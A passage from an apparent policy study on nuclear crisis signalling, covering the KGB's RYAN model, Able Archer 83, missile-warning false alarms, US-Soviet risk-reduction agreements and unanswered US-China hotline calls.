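A public threat can be weaker evidence that a leader will fight than a private one, even if it is harder to back down from. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the White House thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Khrushchev would fight over Berlin. His own public expects tough speeches, so he makes one in 90 percent of weeks if he would fight and 80 percent if he wouldn't. Hearing one raises the estimate only to 53 percent. He sends a tough private message in 60 percent of weeks if he would fight and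 20 percent if he wouldn't, so receiving one would raise the estimate from 50 to 75 percent. He moves troops in 50 percent of weeks if he would fight and 5 percent if he wouldn't, so a troop movement would raise it from 50 to 91 percent.

The study measures what White House officials believed, which could be wrong. An action that strongly affects an adversary's assessment may do so by misleading the adversary, as the shells fired past B-59 did. The study is also about resolve, so it does not test whether private words or withdrawn forces are better at convincing a frightened government that no attack is coming. It covers one crisis from the American side, using records that American officials chose to make and later release. Many of the private Soviet statements survive only in American summaries. Nobody has done a similar study of Soviet papers, so it remains unknown whether the Kremlin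 gave different kinds of American signals the same relative weight.

American officials also had almost five years to learn how Khrushchev behaved, and they could wait to see whether a speech led to action. Even in the 1962 crisis, Kennedy's advisers had thirteen days. A government with only six hours may not have time to follow a private message with an action that confirms it.

Forecasting tools like those the Chinese military has requested would learn mainly from public statements, which were the White House's least informative source on Berlin. Private messages were more informative, but they were far fewer and governments keep them secret, so developers would have little to train on. In an extreme case, only a handful of people in Washington knew of Robert Kennedy's offer to Dobrynin, and Kennedy refused to leave a written copy. Any program estimating American intentions that night from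 the public record would have predicted that the United States would not trade away its missiles in Turkey.

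## Cold War false alarms and the rules for sharing information

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, began work on a forecasting program of roughly this kind, a computer model that would estimate when the United States might be tempted to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The fullest account of it is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advised the White House on intelligence. The board read hundreds of secret documents and held more than 75 interviews, but only with American and British officials.

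### The KGB's computer model

The KGB called the model VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Historians usually shorten this to RYAN and use the name for the whole effort, including the spies who gathered information for it. According to the board, the KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer judge the balance of power without a computer.

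About 200 employees entered fresh data. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves, and other specialists added military and political information. The database held more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to the board's report, quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped*. The KGB reportedly chose these elements from the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War.

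The program scored Soviet power against American power, which it fixed at 100. KGB specialists thought that a score of 60 would keep the Soviet Union safe from a first strike, but wanted 70 to leave a margin. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board's report also contains a claim, whose source is redacted, that the Soviet Union would have attacked first within a few weeks if the score fell below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had ever made plans based on it.

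KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough, so they counted any sign of Soviet weakness as a sign of danger. The score did not measure American intentions, so a fall in Soviet currency reserves could bring it closer to 40 even if those intentions had not changed. The board suspected that the number still impressed Soviet leaders, because almost all of them had trained as engineers and the method looked scientific.

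### How collectors learned to send alarming reports

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, who then ran the KGB and became Soviet leader in November 1982, told a conference of senior KGB officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He made finding evidence of this their first priority. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station a list of 20 tasks, such as checking how much blood the blood banks held and watching the officials who would decide on nuclear war. Headquarters expected 7 to 10 days to pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself. It asked for a report every two weeks, so the whole warning period could have fallen between two reports.

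The list of indicators kept growing. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces files from the Stasi, the East German security service, that include a later catalogue of 292 indicators. KGB officers were to watch for unusual activity in the White House car park, mass slaughter of cattle, and special treatment of the most important documents in the US National Archives. By 1986 the Stasi reckoned it could cover 226 of the 292.

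Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign in these files that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights or decided how many would amount to a warning. This seems to contradict the board's account of a weighted database. Fischer and the board may be describing different things, since the database measured the balance of power and the catalogue listed signs of an approaching attack. But the board used the same name for both, and no one outside Russia has seen the program.

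A long list of unweighted indicators will produce some warnings even in ordinary times. If each of the 292 indicators had a 2 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight, about six would appear on average. An officer who did not know this might think that six signs of war at once were too many to be a coincidence.

Moscow also gave its officers reasons to send bad news. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Many of his colleagues did not believe what they reported. In March 1984 the head of the London station nevertheless ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise that his officers had read about in a British newspaper. It reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". That month a junior officer sent another urgent message after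 listening to the BBC. When the station reported a local campaign for blood donors, Moscow praised the report as especially interesting.

The advisory board called this a self-reinforcing cycle, in which worried leaders asked for more reports and the reports worried them further. If an officer sends an alarming report whether or not an attack is coming, the report has a ratio of 1, in the terms of the earlier warning example. It should leave the leader's estimate unchanged, just as a plain denial should. KGB stations usually left out their sources, so Moscow could not easily tell when a secret cable was repeating a newspaper. A modern program trained on such reports would reproduce their bias, and more computing power would not remove it.

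Some communist officials saw the problem. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought RYAN was a waste of time. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official in Moscow, said that American computers often mistook geese or forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought his government should be as sceptical of its own computers as of American ones.

### Able Archer 83

RYAN is known mostly for one week in November 1983. Relations between the superpowers were then probably at their worst in 20 years. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet planners thought could reach Moscow in about eight minutes.

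From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons. A British intelligence report of March 1984 wrongly dated it 2 to 11 November, and Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) corrected the same mistake in a scholarly article. The exercise differed from earlier ones in ways that a nervous observer might notice. NATO used new procedures and message formats, and its forces went through each stage of alert on paper instead of starting at the highest. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads.

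Soviet forces reacted more strongly to this exercise than to previous ones. The board reported more than 36 intelligence flights, a halt to other flying from 4 to 10 November, and helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness. He wrote a memo as he retired in 1989, asking what might have happened if the United States had begun its own precautionary alert.

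Gordievsky supplied the main link to RYAN. He said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram that reported a nonexistent alert at American bases and implied that the countdown to a nuclear attack might have begun. In a 1997 study for the CIA, Fischer judged that Soviet fears in this period were largely genuine. He later admitted that the stark tone of Gordievsky's accounts and published cables had influenced him too much.

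In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles makes the strongest case that war was never close. He used archives from across the former Soviet bloc and found that RYAN was still a research project in November 1983. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief, had told the East Germans a month earlier that "central and fundamental decisions" about it were still to come. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram in the archives.

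Miles also shows that the communist governments knew a lot about the exercise. East German officers had an accurate outline of its script beforehand. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to NATO's hourly test of its nuclear communications and believed that they would recognise a real order. The Politburo discussed domestic matters at its next meeting, on 15 November. Miles dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, which suggests that Soviet commanders did not fear that the exercise hid an attack.

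Perroots's memo became public in 2021, and Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, again rejected the idea of a near-war. In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages, including the memo, from its official history. The National Security Archive republished them that November, along with other records that conflict with Miles's view. In one, two senior CIA officials call the Soviet air alert "a worrisome episode" and accept that another officer in Perroots's position might have recommended an American alert, with serious consequences. In another, a February 1984 military journal article, a Soviet colonel writes that NATO's recent exercises were hard to distinguish from real preparations for attack.

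These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because much of the evidence for danger concerns air force units and much of the evidence against it concerns the Politburo. Soviet aircrews in East Germany and Poland probably prepared for a possible war, but there is little sign that their political leaders expected one or thought about striking first. Miles's witnesses had reasons to play down a panic, and many Russian records remain closed, but a frightened leadership would probably have left more evidence. The plausible path to war was for the two air forces to raise their readiness in response to each other. RYAN may have worsened the mood in Moscow, but there is no good evidence that it caused the alert.

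American analysts made the opposite mistake to the KGB's. In May 1984 the intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought this far too confident. It wanted analysts to set out every serious explanation and rate each one on how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose they thought it 80 percent likely that Soviet talk of war was propaganda and 20 percent likely that it was real fear. If wrongly rejecting the propaganda explanation would do 5 units of harm and wrongly rejecting the fear explanation would do 500, the expected harm from rejecting them would be 4 and 100 units respectively. The less likely explanation would then deserve more of the president's attention, but a program that reports only the most likely explanation would leave it out.

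### The false alarms

RYAN estimated a danger over months or years, but missile warning systems had to detect an attack within minutes, and they caused some much more immediate scares.

| Date | What the machines showed | What corrected them | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America | Satellites and radars had detected no attack | Less than ten minutes |
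| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles, up to 2,200 | Satellites and radars had detected no attack | About 30 minutes for the whole incident |
| 26 September 1983 | American missile launches | The duty officer's judgement, and later the absence of anything on radar | The officer decided at once; radar took several minutes more |
| 25 January 1995 | One missile rising off the coast of Norway | Radar tracking showed that it was not heading for Russia | Several minutes |

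In 1979, someone fed test data into the live warning system of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, described this as inadvertent. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the display was so convincing because the test data simulated a full-scale attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and appeared at other command posts as well as at NORAD. Officers could therefore rule out a fault in one display. But the command posts all got their data from the same place, so their agreement added no more evidence than the second alarm from an identical tool in the earlier example. The satellites and radars provided a real check because the test data had not passed through them.

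Before the answer came, American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the president's emergency command aircraft took off (Kimball, 2019).

In 1980, a different fault caused three more false alarms within two weeks. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Jimmy Carter, traces them to one component in NORAD's computers. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages looked like real warnings except that they gave the number of missiles as zero, and the faulty component sometimes replaced zeros with twos. The first error, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it.

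On 3 June the error lasted about half an hour. A military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned it was a false alarm. Kimball dates the call to Brzezinski to June 1980, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates it to November 1979. After the 3 June error, NORAD changed its program to catch the error if it came back. When it did, on 6 June, the changed program did not identify it immediately. Some bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, as the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records.

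These were the worst cases among many. An investigation for the Senate Committee on Armed Services (1980) counted 147 false indications in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to consider whether an attack was under way. That is about one every four days. This practice probably helped officers stay calm, but it may also have taught them to expect every alarm to be false. Marshall Shulman, who advised the State Department on Soviet affairs, wrote after the 1979 alarm that the complacency about such incidents disturbed him.

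The Soviet alarm came in 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, from a satellite system that had been in service for about a year. Miles describes the signal as a "mass launch", but Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, later said it showed five missiles. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with so few, and he did not trust the new system. He reported a false alarm, and no missiles appeared on Soviet radar. Engineers eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

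Miles argues that commanders who truly feared a surprise attack would have questioned Petrov's decision, but they accepted it straight away. This is reasonable evidence that they did not truly fear one. It is less reassuring about the system, because the first check was one man's opinion of how Americans would fight. A more cautious American plan or a less sceptical officer could have changed the result.

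In 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice, which would have prevented the alarm, did not reach the Russian radar crews. On their screens, the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, possibly fired to blind Russian radars at the start of a larger attack. The crews' warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to responding, because relations with the United States were good and one missile was weak evidence of an attack.

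In all four cases, people had evidence that was unaffected by the machine's error, and enough time to use it. In 1979 and 1980, officers knew there was no attack because the displays showed one but the sensors did not. Software that merges its sources into one alert could hide such a discrepancy.

### The agreements of 1971 and 1972

Well before these alarms, the superpowers had agreed to warn each other about some accidents in the Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971. Each government must tell the other immediately about an accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war. It must also report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. Each side promised advance notice of missile tests that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other. Urgent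 messages could go over the hotline.

The agreement lets the government that gets the alarm decide whether it is dangerous enough to report, and that government may not want to admit that its computers failed. Brezhnev learned of the November 1979 alarm after the event and wrote to Carter to complain about the danger. The two governments have published little about how they have used the agreement, so there is no good way to tell whether it has prevented anything.

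The evidence is better for the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972. American and Soviet warships had spent years following, crowding and sometimes hitting each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close by, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The two navies promised to give mariners three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea. They also agreed to exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, and to meet every year to go over complaints.

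American naval officials reported that serious incidents became much less common after the 1972 agreement. The two navies continued to meet even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Part of the improvement may have come from better relations in the early 1970s, and nobody can say how many collisions there would have been without the agreement. The agreement did not settle disputes over where ships had a right to sail. In February 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

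Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control helps explain why this agreement was easier to keep than most. A captain can see whether a nearby ship is pointing its guns, so neither navy had to let inspectors aboard or reveal secrets. The meetings were also private and between professional sailors, who had their own reasons to avoid collisions. The agreement gave those sailors a way to tell ordinary surveillance from preparation for an attack. Under it, the Blue frigate's captain would know that a Red destroyer aiming its launchers at him was either breaking the rules or getting ready to fire.

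### Launch notices and the centres that carry them

In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted a more ambitious plan for officers from both countries to help manage crises, but the governments settled for a direct link between the two offices for sending text and images. Staff are on duty at all hours to exchange the notices that arms control agreements require, and they leave urgent talks between leaders to the hotline.

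Under an agreement signed in May 1988, each side must also use the centres to announce every launch of a long-range ballistic missile, from land or from a submarine, at least 24 hours ahead. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. The 1971 agreement had covered only tests flying towards the other country.

Notices of this kind give a radar crew a harmless explanation before the missile appears, but they also make a missing notice more alarming. Suppose only 1 launch in 1,001 is an attack, and an attacker never sends a notice. If half of all harmless launches came without notice, an unannounced launch would have about a 0.2 percent chance of being an attack. If only 1 in 100 harmless launches came without notice, the chance would be about 9 percent. A reliable system therefore has to get each notice reliably from the office that receives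 it to the person watching the screen. In 1995 the notice went through ordinary diplomatic channels and did not reach the radar crew. The 1988 agreement did not apply to the rocket, because Norway was not a party and the rocket was not a strategic missile.

The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002, partly filled this gap. Its more than 140 member countries are expected to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. Russia, Norway and the United States belong to it. China does not, and it is also not a party to the agreements Washington and Moscow made in 1971, 1972, 1987 and 1988.

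Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the risk reduction centres exchanged more than 25,000 messages, but it is hard to know how many false alarms these prevented. More direct evidence that the link can work during a war comes from November 2024, when Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Both governments said that Russia had warned the United States through the centres shortly before the launch, and the Kremlin said it did so 30 minutes before. The 1988 agreement did not require this warning because the missile's range was too short. Russia evidently wanted to threaten Ukraine and its supporters without making American officers think that a nuclear attack had begun.

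### The warning centre that never opened

The most ambitious plan would have given each side some of the other's sensor data. In September 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share data on missile launches from their early warning systems. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers would have worked there side by side, viewing processed data from both countries' satellites and radars. The data would have covered launches by other countries as well as their own.

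A temporary version had already worked. In late 1999 both governments worried that computers might fail when the date changed to 2000, so Russian officers went to a centre in Colorado and watched American warning data with their hosts. They saw Russia fire short-range missiles into Chechnya, and no one mistook the missiles for anything else. But the trial was short, relations were friendly at the time, and the two sides had planned it for months.

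The permanent centre never opened. Plans for it stalled over who would pay taxes and who would be liable for accidents, and then worsening relations and disputes about missile defence removed the political will to settle these questions.

The design might have been very useful in 1995, because Russia's satellite coverage had gaps and an American officer could have shown Russian colleagues where the rocket came from. It would have helped less if Russia feared an attack by the United States itself. A government planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to send accurate data about it, so American data showing no launch would have been little better than a denial. The centre's data would have been most convincing about launches by third countries, or when Russian sensors could confirm part of it. Processing the data before sharing it would have protected each side's secrets but made the data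 harder to check.

### What still operates after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had required both countries to exchange data on their missiles and bombers twice a year, to report when they moved or changed them, and to allow inspections. Much of this had stopped earlier. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. A Russian deputy foreign minister then said that all notices would stop, but the foreign ministry clarified that launch notices under the 1988 agreement would continue.

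The agreements of 1971, 1972, 1987 and 1988 did not depend on New START, so they did not expire with it. The risk reduction centres therefore still have a legal basis and launch notices to transmit. It is harder to judge how well the sea agreement works, because the two governments publish little about how often their navies still meet. The Moscow data centre was agreed but has not been set up. The existing agreements were all written for missiles, warships and nuclear accidents, though governments have begun to consider similar rules for AI.

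The treaty's end also affects the AI systems that now help assess an adversary. When Russia reported that it had moved a missile to a repair plant, American analysts could match the report with satellite pictures and learn what a harmless move looked like. Thousands of such reports would help train and test a warning program, which has almost no real attacks to learn from. Its designers will now get fewer examples of ordinary activity that the other side has explained.

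## How crisis channels have worked since the Cold War

China belongs to none of the agreements that Washington and Moscow made between 1971 and 1988, so it and the United States have had to set up their own channels. In January 1998 they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from both sides meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. That April they announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. According to *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023), Bill Clinton used the link that year to ask Jiang Zemin to help persuade Pakistan not to test nuclear weapons.

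### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Clinton wanted to tell President Jiang Zemin it was a mistake, and to ask for help with the crowds that had trapped the American ambassador in the embassy in Beijing. The Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999) reports that Jiang did not respond, although he talked to Boris Yeltsin the following Monday on the line between Beijing and Moscow. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000) records that Jiang finally spoke to Clinton on 14 May. Clinton had already apologised in public and by letter, so Jiang can't have learned much from the call.

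In 1969, two years after his hotline exchange with Johnson, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone Mao Zedong during the fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border. The Chinese operator called him a revisionist and refused to connect him.

Washington also tried to explain the Belgrade bombing with evidence. The U.S. State Department's *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999) contains the briefing that an American envoy gave in Beijing on 17 June. American officers had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but used a faulty method to locate it. Checking the target against databases did not reveal the mistake because none of them had the embassy's correct location. The databases shared an error, like the two warning tools in the earlier example. China's government did not accept the explanation, and it had no way to inspect the databases.

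On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed at a Chinese base with 24 people aboard. Darryl Johnson, then a State Department official responsible for East Asia, described what followed to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats. Ambassador Joseph Prueher asked for a meeting at once, but it was a Sunday and nobody was at the foreign ministry. Johnson heard later that most of China's leaders had been out planting trees for Arbor Day. An assistant foreign minister received Prueher almost twelve hours after the collision.

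The meeting did not resolve the dispute. The Chinese official said that the American plane had run into the fighter. Prueher, a former naval aviator, gave the plane's position, speed and course, and pointed out that a slower aircraft can't overtake a faster one, but the official repeated his version. The foreign ministry promised the Americans access to the crew on the second day, but the officers on Hainan made them wait until late on the third. Then Jiang left for Latin America, and the talks almost stopped. A participant interviewed by The Wire China recalled that the White House also had to wait for the mourning for the pilot to end, without knowing how long it would last. After eleven days, China agreed to release the crew in return for a letter saying that the United States was sorry about the pilot's death and sorry that the base had not received the plane's distress call.

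The delay frustrated Washington but did not make it fear an attack. Secretary of State Colin Powell had decided early that the collision was an accident, because the Chinese were too surprised to have planned it.

American officials had long wanted a line between the U.S. and Chinese militaries. Beijing agreed in principle in November 2007, and the formal agreement followed in February 2008. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* explains that one capital sends the other a request for a call or video conference, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, although officials may talk immediately if both want to. David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings, but when the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders and nothing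 further happened.

In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, who was advising the head of the US Navy, recalled that the Americans called and no one answered. The two militaries did not speak until about 24 hours later.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, could reach his Chinese counterpart. China then suspended several regular exchanges, including the maritime talks that the South China Morning Post describes as a way to avoid collisions. But Xi Jinping had warned Joe Biden about the visit by telephone five days before Pelosi arrived, so the two presidents already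 knew each other's positions.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call on the defence line, but the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused. China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". American officials had thought the line was meant for this kind of incident. According to Chen, Chinese diplomats had also been slow to answer questions while the balloon was still in the air, apparently because they did not think it was important.

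| Incident | Who sought contact | First response | Time until a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombing, 1999 | President Clinton | Jiang did not take the call | About 6 days |
| Aircraft collision, 2001 | Ambassador Prueher | Nobody at the ministry | Almost 12 hours |
| Surveillance ship, 2009 | US Navy | Nobody picked up | About 24 hours |
| Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Austin and Milley | Counterparts unavailable | More than 3 months (defence ministers) |
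| Balloon, 2023 | Austin | Wei refused | About 14 months (defence ministers) |

None of these conversations would have taken place within Blue and Red's six hours. But neither side seriously expected a war in any of the five incidents, so China risked little by staying silent. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of what Beijing would do if it thought an attack was coming.

### Why Beijing stays silent

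The way China makes decisions is part of the explanation. Freeman and McFarland write that officials below the top have little authority to speak for the government, and that anyone who dealt with foreigners on their own initiative could be accused of foreign influence. Officials therefore wait until the leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. Messages may also have to be routed within China. In an interview with Mishra (2024), in *China*, the nuclear expert Tong Zhao cites reports that messages on the defence lines first go to a telecommunications office in the leaders' compound, which then decides which military body should get them.

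Beijing also objects that hotlines may encourage American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast, as they often do, by making it safer. Freeman and McFarland compare this view to a complaint about giving seat belts to speeding drivers. The reasoning is valid in principle, since the total danger would not change if a hotline halved the danger of each encounter but American forces then ran twice as many patrols. However, the United States ran such patrols before it had any hotline to Beijing and continued them when China stopped answering, so hotlines probably have little effect on their number.

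Silence can be useful to China too. Chinese military writers describe crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a leader who answers the telephone early may seem to be giving in. Not answering also leaves Washington unsure what will happen next, which puts pressure on the Americans in roughly the way Schelling described, by letting the risk grow for both sides.

Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China can't be as open as the United States because its military is weaker, whereas the Cold War superpowers were roughly equal. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing cares more about building a force that can retaliate, and keeping it secret, than about reassuring others. This is close to Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections, since openness is riskier for a state whose forces are vulnerable.

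American officials reply that an accident can happen before officials in Beijing have agreed on what to say. Lyle Morris, who handled China policy at the Pentagon from 2019 to 2021, feared a repeat of the 2001 collision in a more hostile political climate. The U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) calls for a wider range of military contacts for the same reason. The Americans have the better case on accidents, because two governments that both want to avoid a fight lose time when one won't talk, but their case is weaker when they treat every refusal as a sign of danger.

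Suppose Washington thinks there is a 5 percent chance that China is preparing an attack, and Beijing then ignores a call. If Beijing would ignore it 95 percent of the time when preparing an attack and 80 percent of the time when merely angry, the estimate should rise only to about 6 percent. An official who expects Beijing to behave as Moscow did might think the second figure is only 10 percent, and would then raise the estimate to 33 percent. A program trained on the American-Soviet record could make the same mistake. One trained on the Chinese record would avoid it, but an unanswered call would barely change its estimate, even if an attack was coming.

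Freeman and McFarland think the United States should stop counting on Beijing to answer quickly and look for contacts that China is less likely to cut off. They support a text-only line on which an official could confirm that a message had arrived without replying to it. A junior Chinese officer could do this without claiming to speak for the leadership, and the Americans would at least know that their message had not been lost the way the notice to the Soviet submarines was in 1962.

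### The calls that Beijing did take

In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States before its presidential election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October and told him that the United States was not planning one. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, and the two men talked for over an hour. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa revealed the calls in their 2021 book *Peril*. In their account, Milley promised to call Li before any attack.

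Chen attributes Li's openness in January mostly to uncertainty about American politics. But Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that China had asked for the second call on 31 December, before the attack on the Capitol, so the attack can't have prompted the request. His date also means that a call Beijing wanted took eight days to arrange.

Milley could reassure Li only because somebody had told the Americans that China was afraid. Freeman and McFarland partly credit Track 2 talks, unofficial meetings between scholars, retired officers and others outside government. Chinese worries had reached the Pentagon through these talks. Blue has no such help in the strait and doesn't know that its submarines have frightened Red.

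Milley's words were cheap talk, but the arms-race model discussed earlier suggests they may still have helped. Woodward and Costa also report that Milley arranged for military exercises in the Pacific to be postponed in January, a change Chinese forces could observe. His promise to call ahead was less convincing, since a general can't commit a president to giving up surprise.

It is hard to say what the calls prevented. The evidence that China was afraid comes from American intelligence, and Beijing has published no account of how Li or Xi reacted. The election passed without an attack, which would have calmed Chinese leaders whether or not anyone had called. Freeman and McFarland's comparison with the balloon is still useful, because China talked when it thought it might be attacked and refused when it thought the Americans wanted to explain away something they had done. Zhao similarly says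 that Beijing prefers private, direct talks when it is truly worried about escalation.

After the calls became public, some Republican politicians accused Milley of going behind the president's back and demanded his removal, although he testified that the defence secretary had ordered the October call. Another general might now hesitate to make such a call. This is a version of the problem Gyarmathy and Lukyanov describe, in which a leak affects people who had no part in the original conversation.

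### Warnings to Moscow

By the autumn of 2021 American intelligence agencies believed that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. In early November Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow. Burns met senior security officials, spoke to Vladimir Putin by telephone, and told them what the United States had seen and how it would respond. He later said he came away more troubled than before. Putin went on to invade, even though the private warning had given him the kind of quiet way out that Kurizaki's theory recommends. He could have dropped the plan without much embarrassment because his government was denying that it had one.

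The American and British governments then began to publish what they knew. In December 2021 American officials described Russian plans for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January 2022 Britain named a politician whom it said Moscow was considering as a new leader for Ukraine. On 3 February the United States said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners. No such film appeared, but nobody outside Moscow can tell whether the disclosure stopped it.

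Russia invaded on 24 February, so the disclosures failed as deterrence. They may have prepared allied governments to agree on sanctions quickly. Many French and German officials doubted the warnings until the last days, partly because they remembered the false American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Ukraine's own leaders also played down the danger in public. Washington released more intelligence than it normally did, but usually withheld the intercepts and sources behind its claims. Foreign governments could check the satellite pictures of Russian troops, but the pictures did not show what Putin had decided.

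Publishing a warning worked better against a forgery. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. Ukrainian officials had warned about two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video, and Zelensky quickly responded with a real video. The fake was crude, so the case is limited evidence of how people would react to a convincing one.

Washington broke off its formal strategic stability talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The two militaries still opened a new communication line on 1 March 2022 to avoid accidental clashes. That November, an American official told Reuters that the two sides had used it once, when the Americans raised concerns about Russian operations near important Ukrainian infrastructure.

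The most serious nuclear scare of the war came that autumn, when Russian forces were retreating. On 23 October the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and claimed that Ukraine was preparing to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. The three Western governments rejected the claim, and some officials feared that Russia was preparing an excuse to escalate. Ukraine invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to the sites Russia had named. On 3 November the agency reported that its inspectors had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. Ukraine answered the accusation with evidence other governments could trust, but doing so took eleven days, far longer than Blue and Red have.

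On 14 November Burns met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in Ankara. The White House said Burns was there to warn Russia about the consequences of using nuclear weapons and was not negotiating over Ukraine. In 2024 Burns said there had been a genuine risk that Russia would use nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2022. Russia did not, but the warning in Ankara is only one possible reason. China and India had spoken out against nuclear use or nuclear threats, and Putin may never have been close to using them. Russian troops had also finished withdrawing from the city of Kherson three days before the meeting, so the point at which a collapsing front might have tempted Moscow to use nuclear weapons had probably passed.

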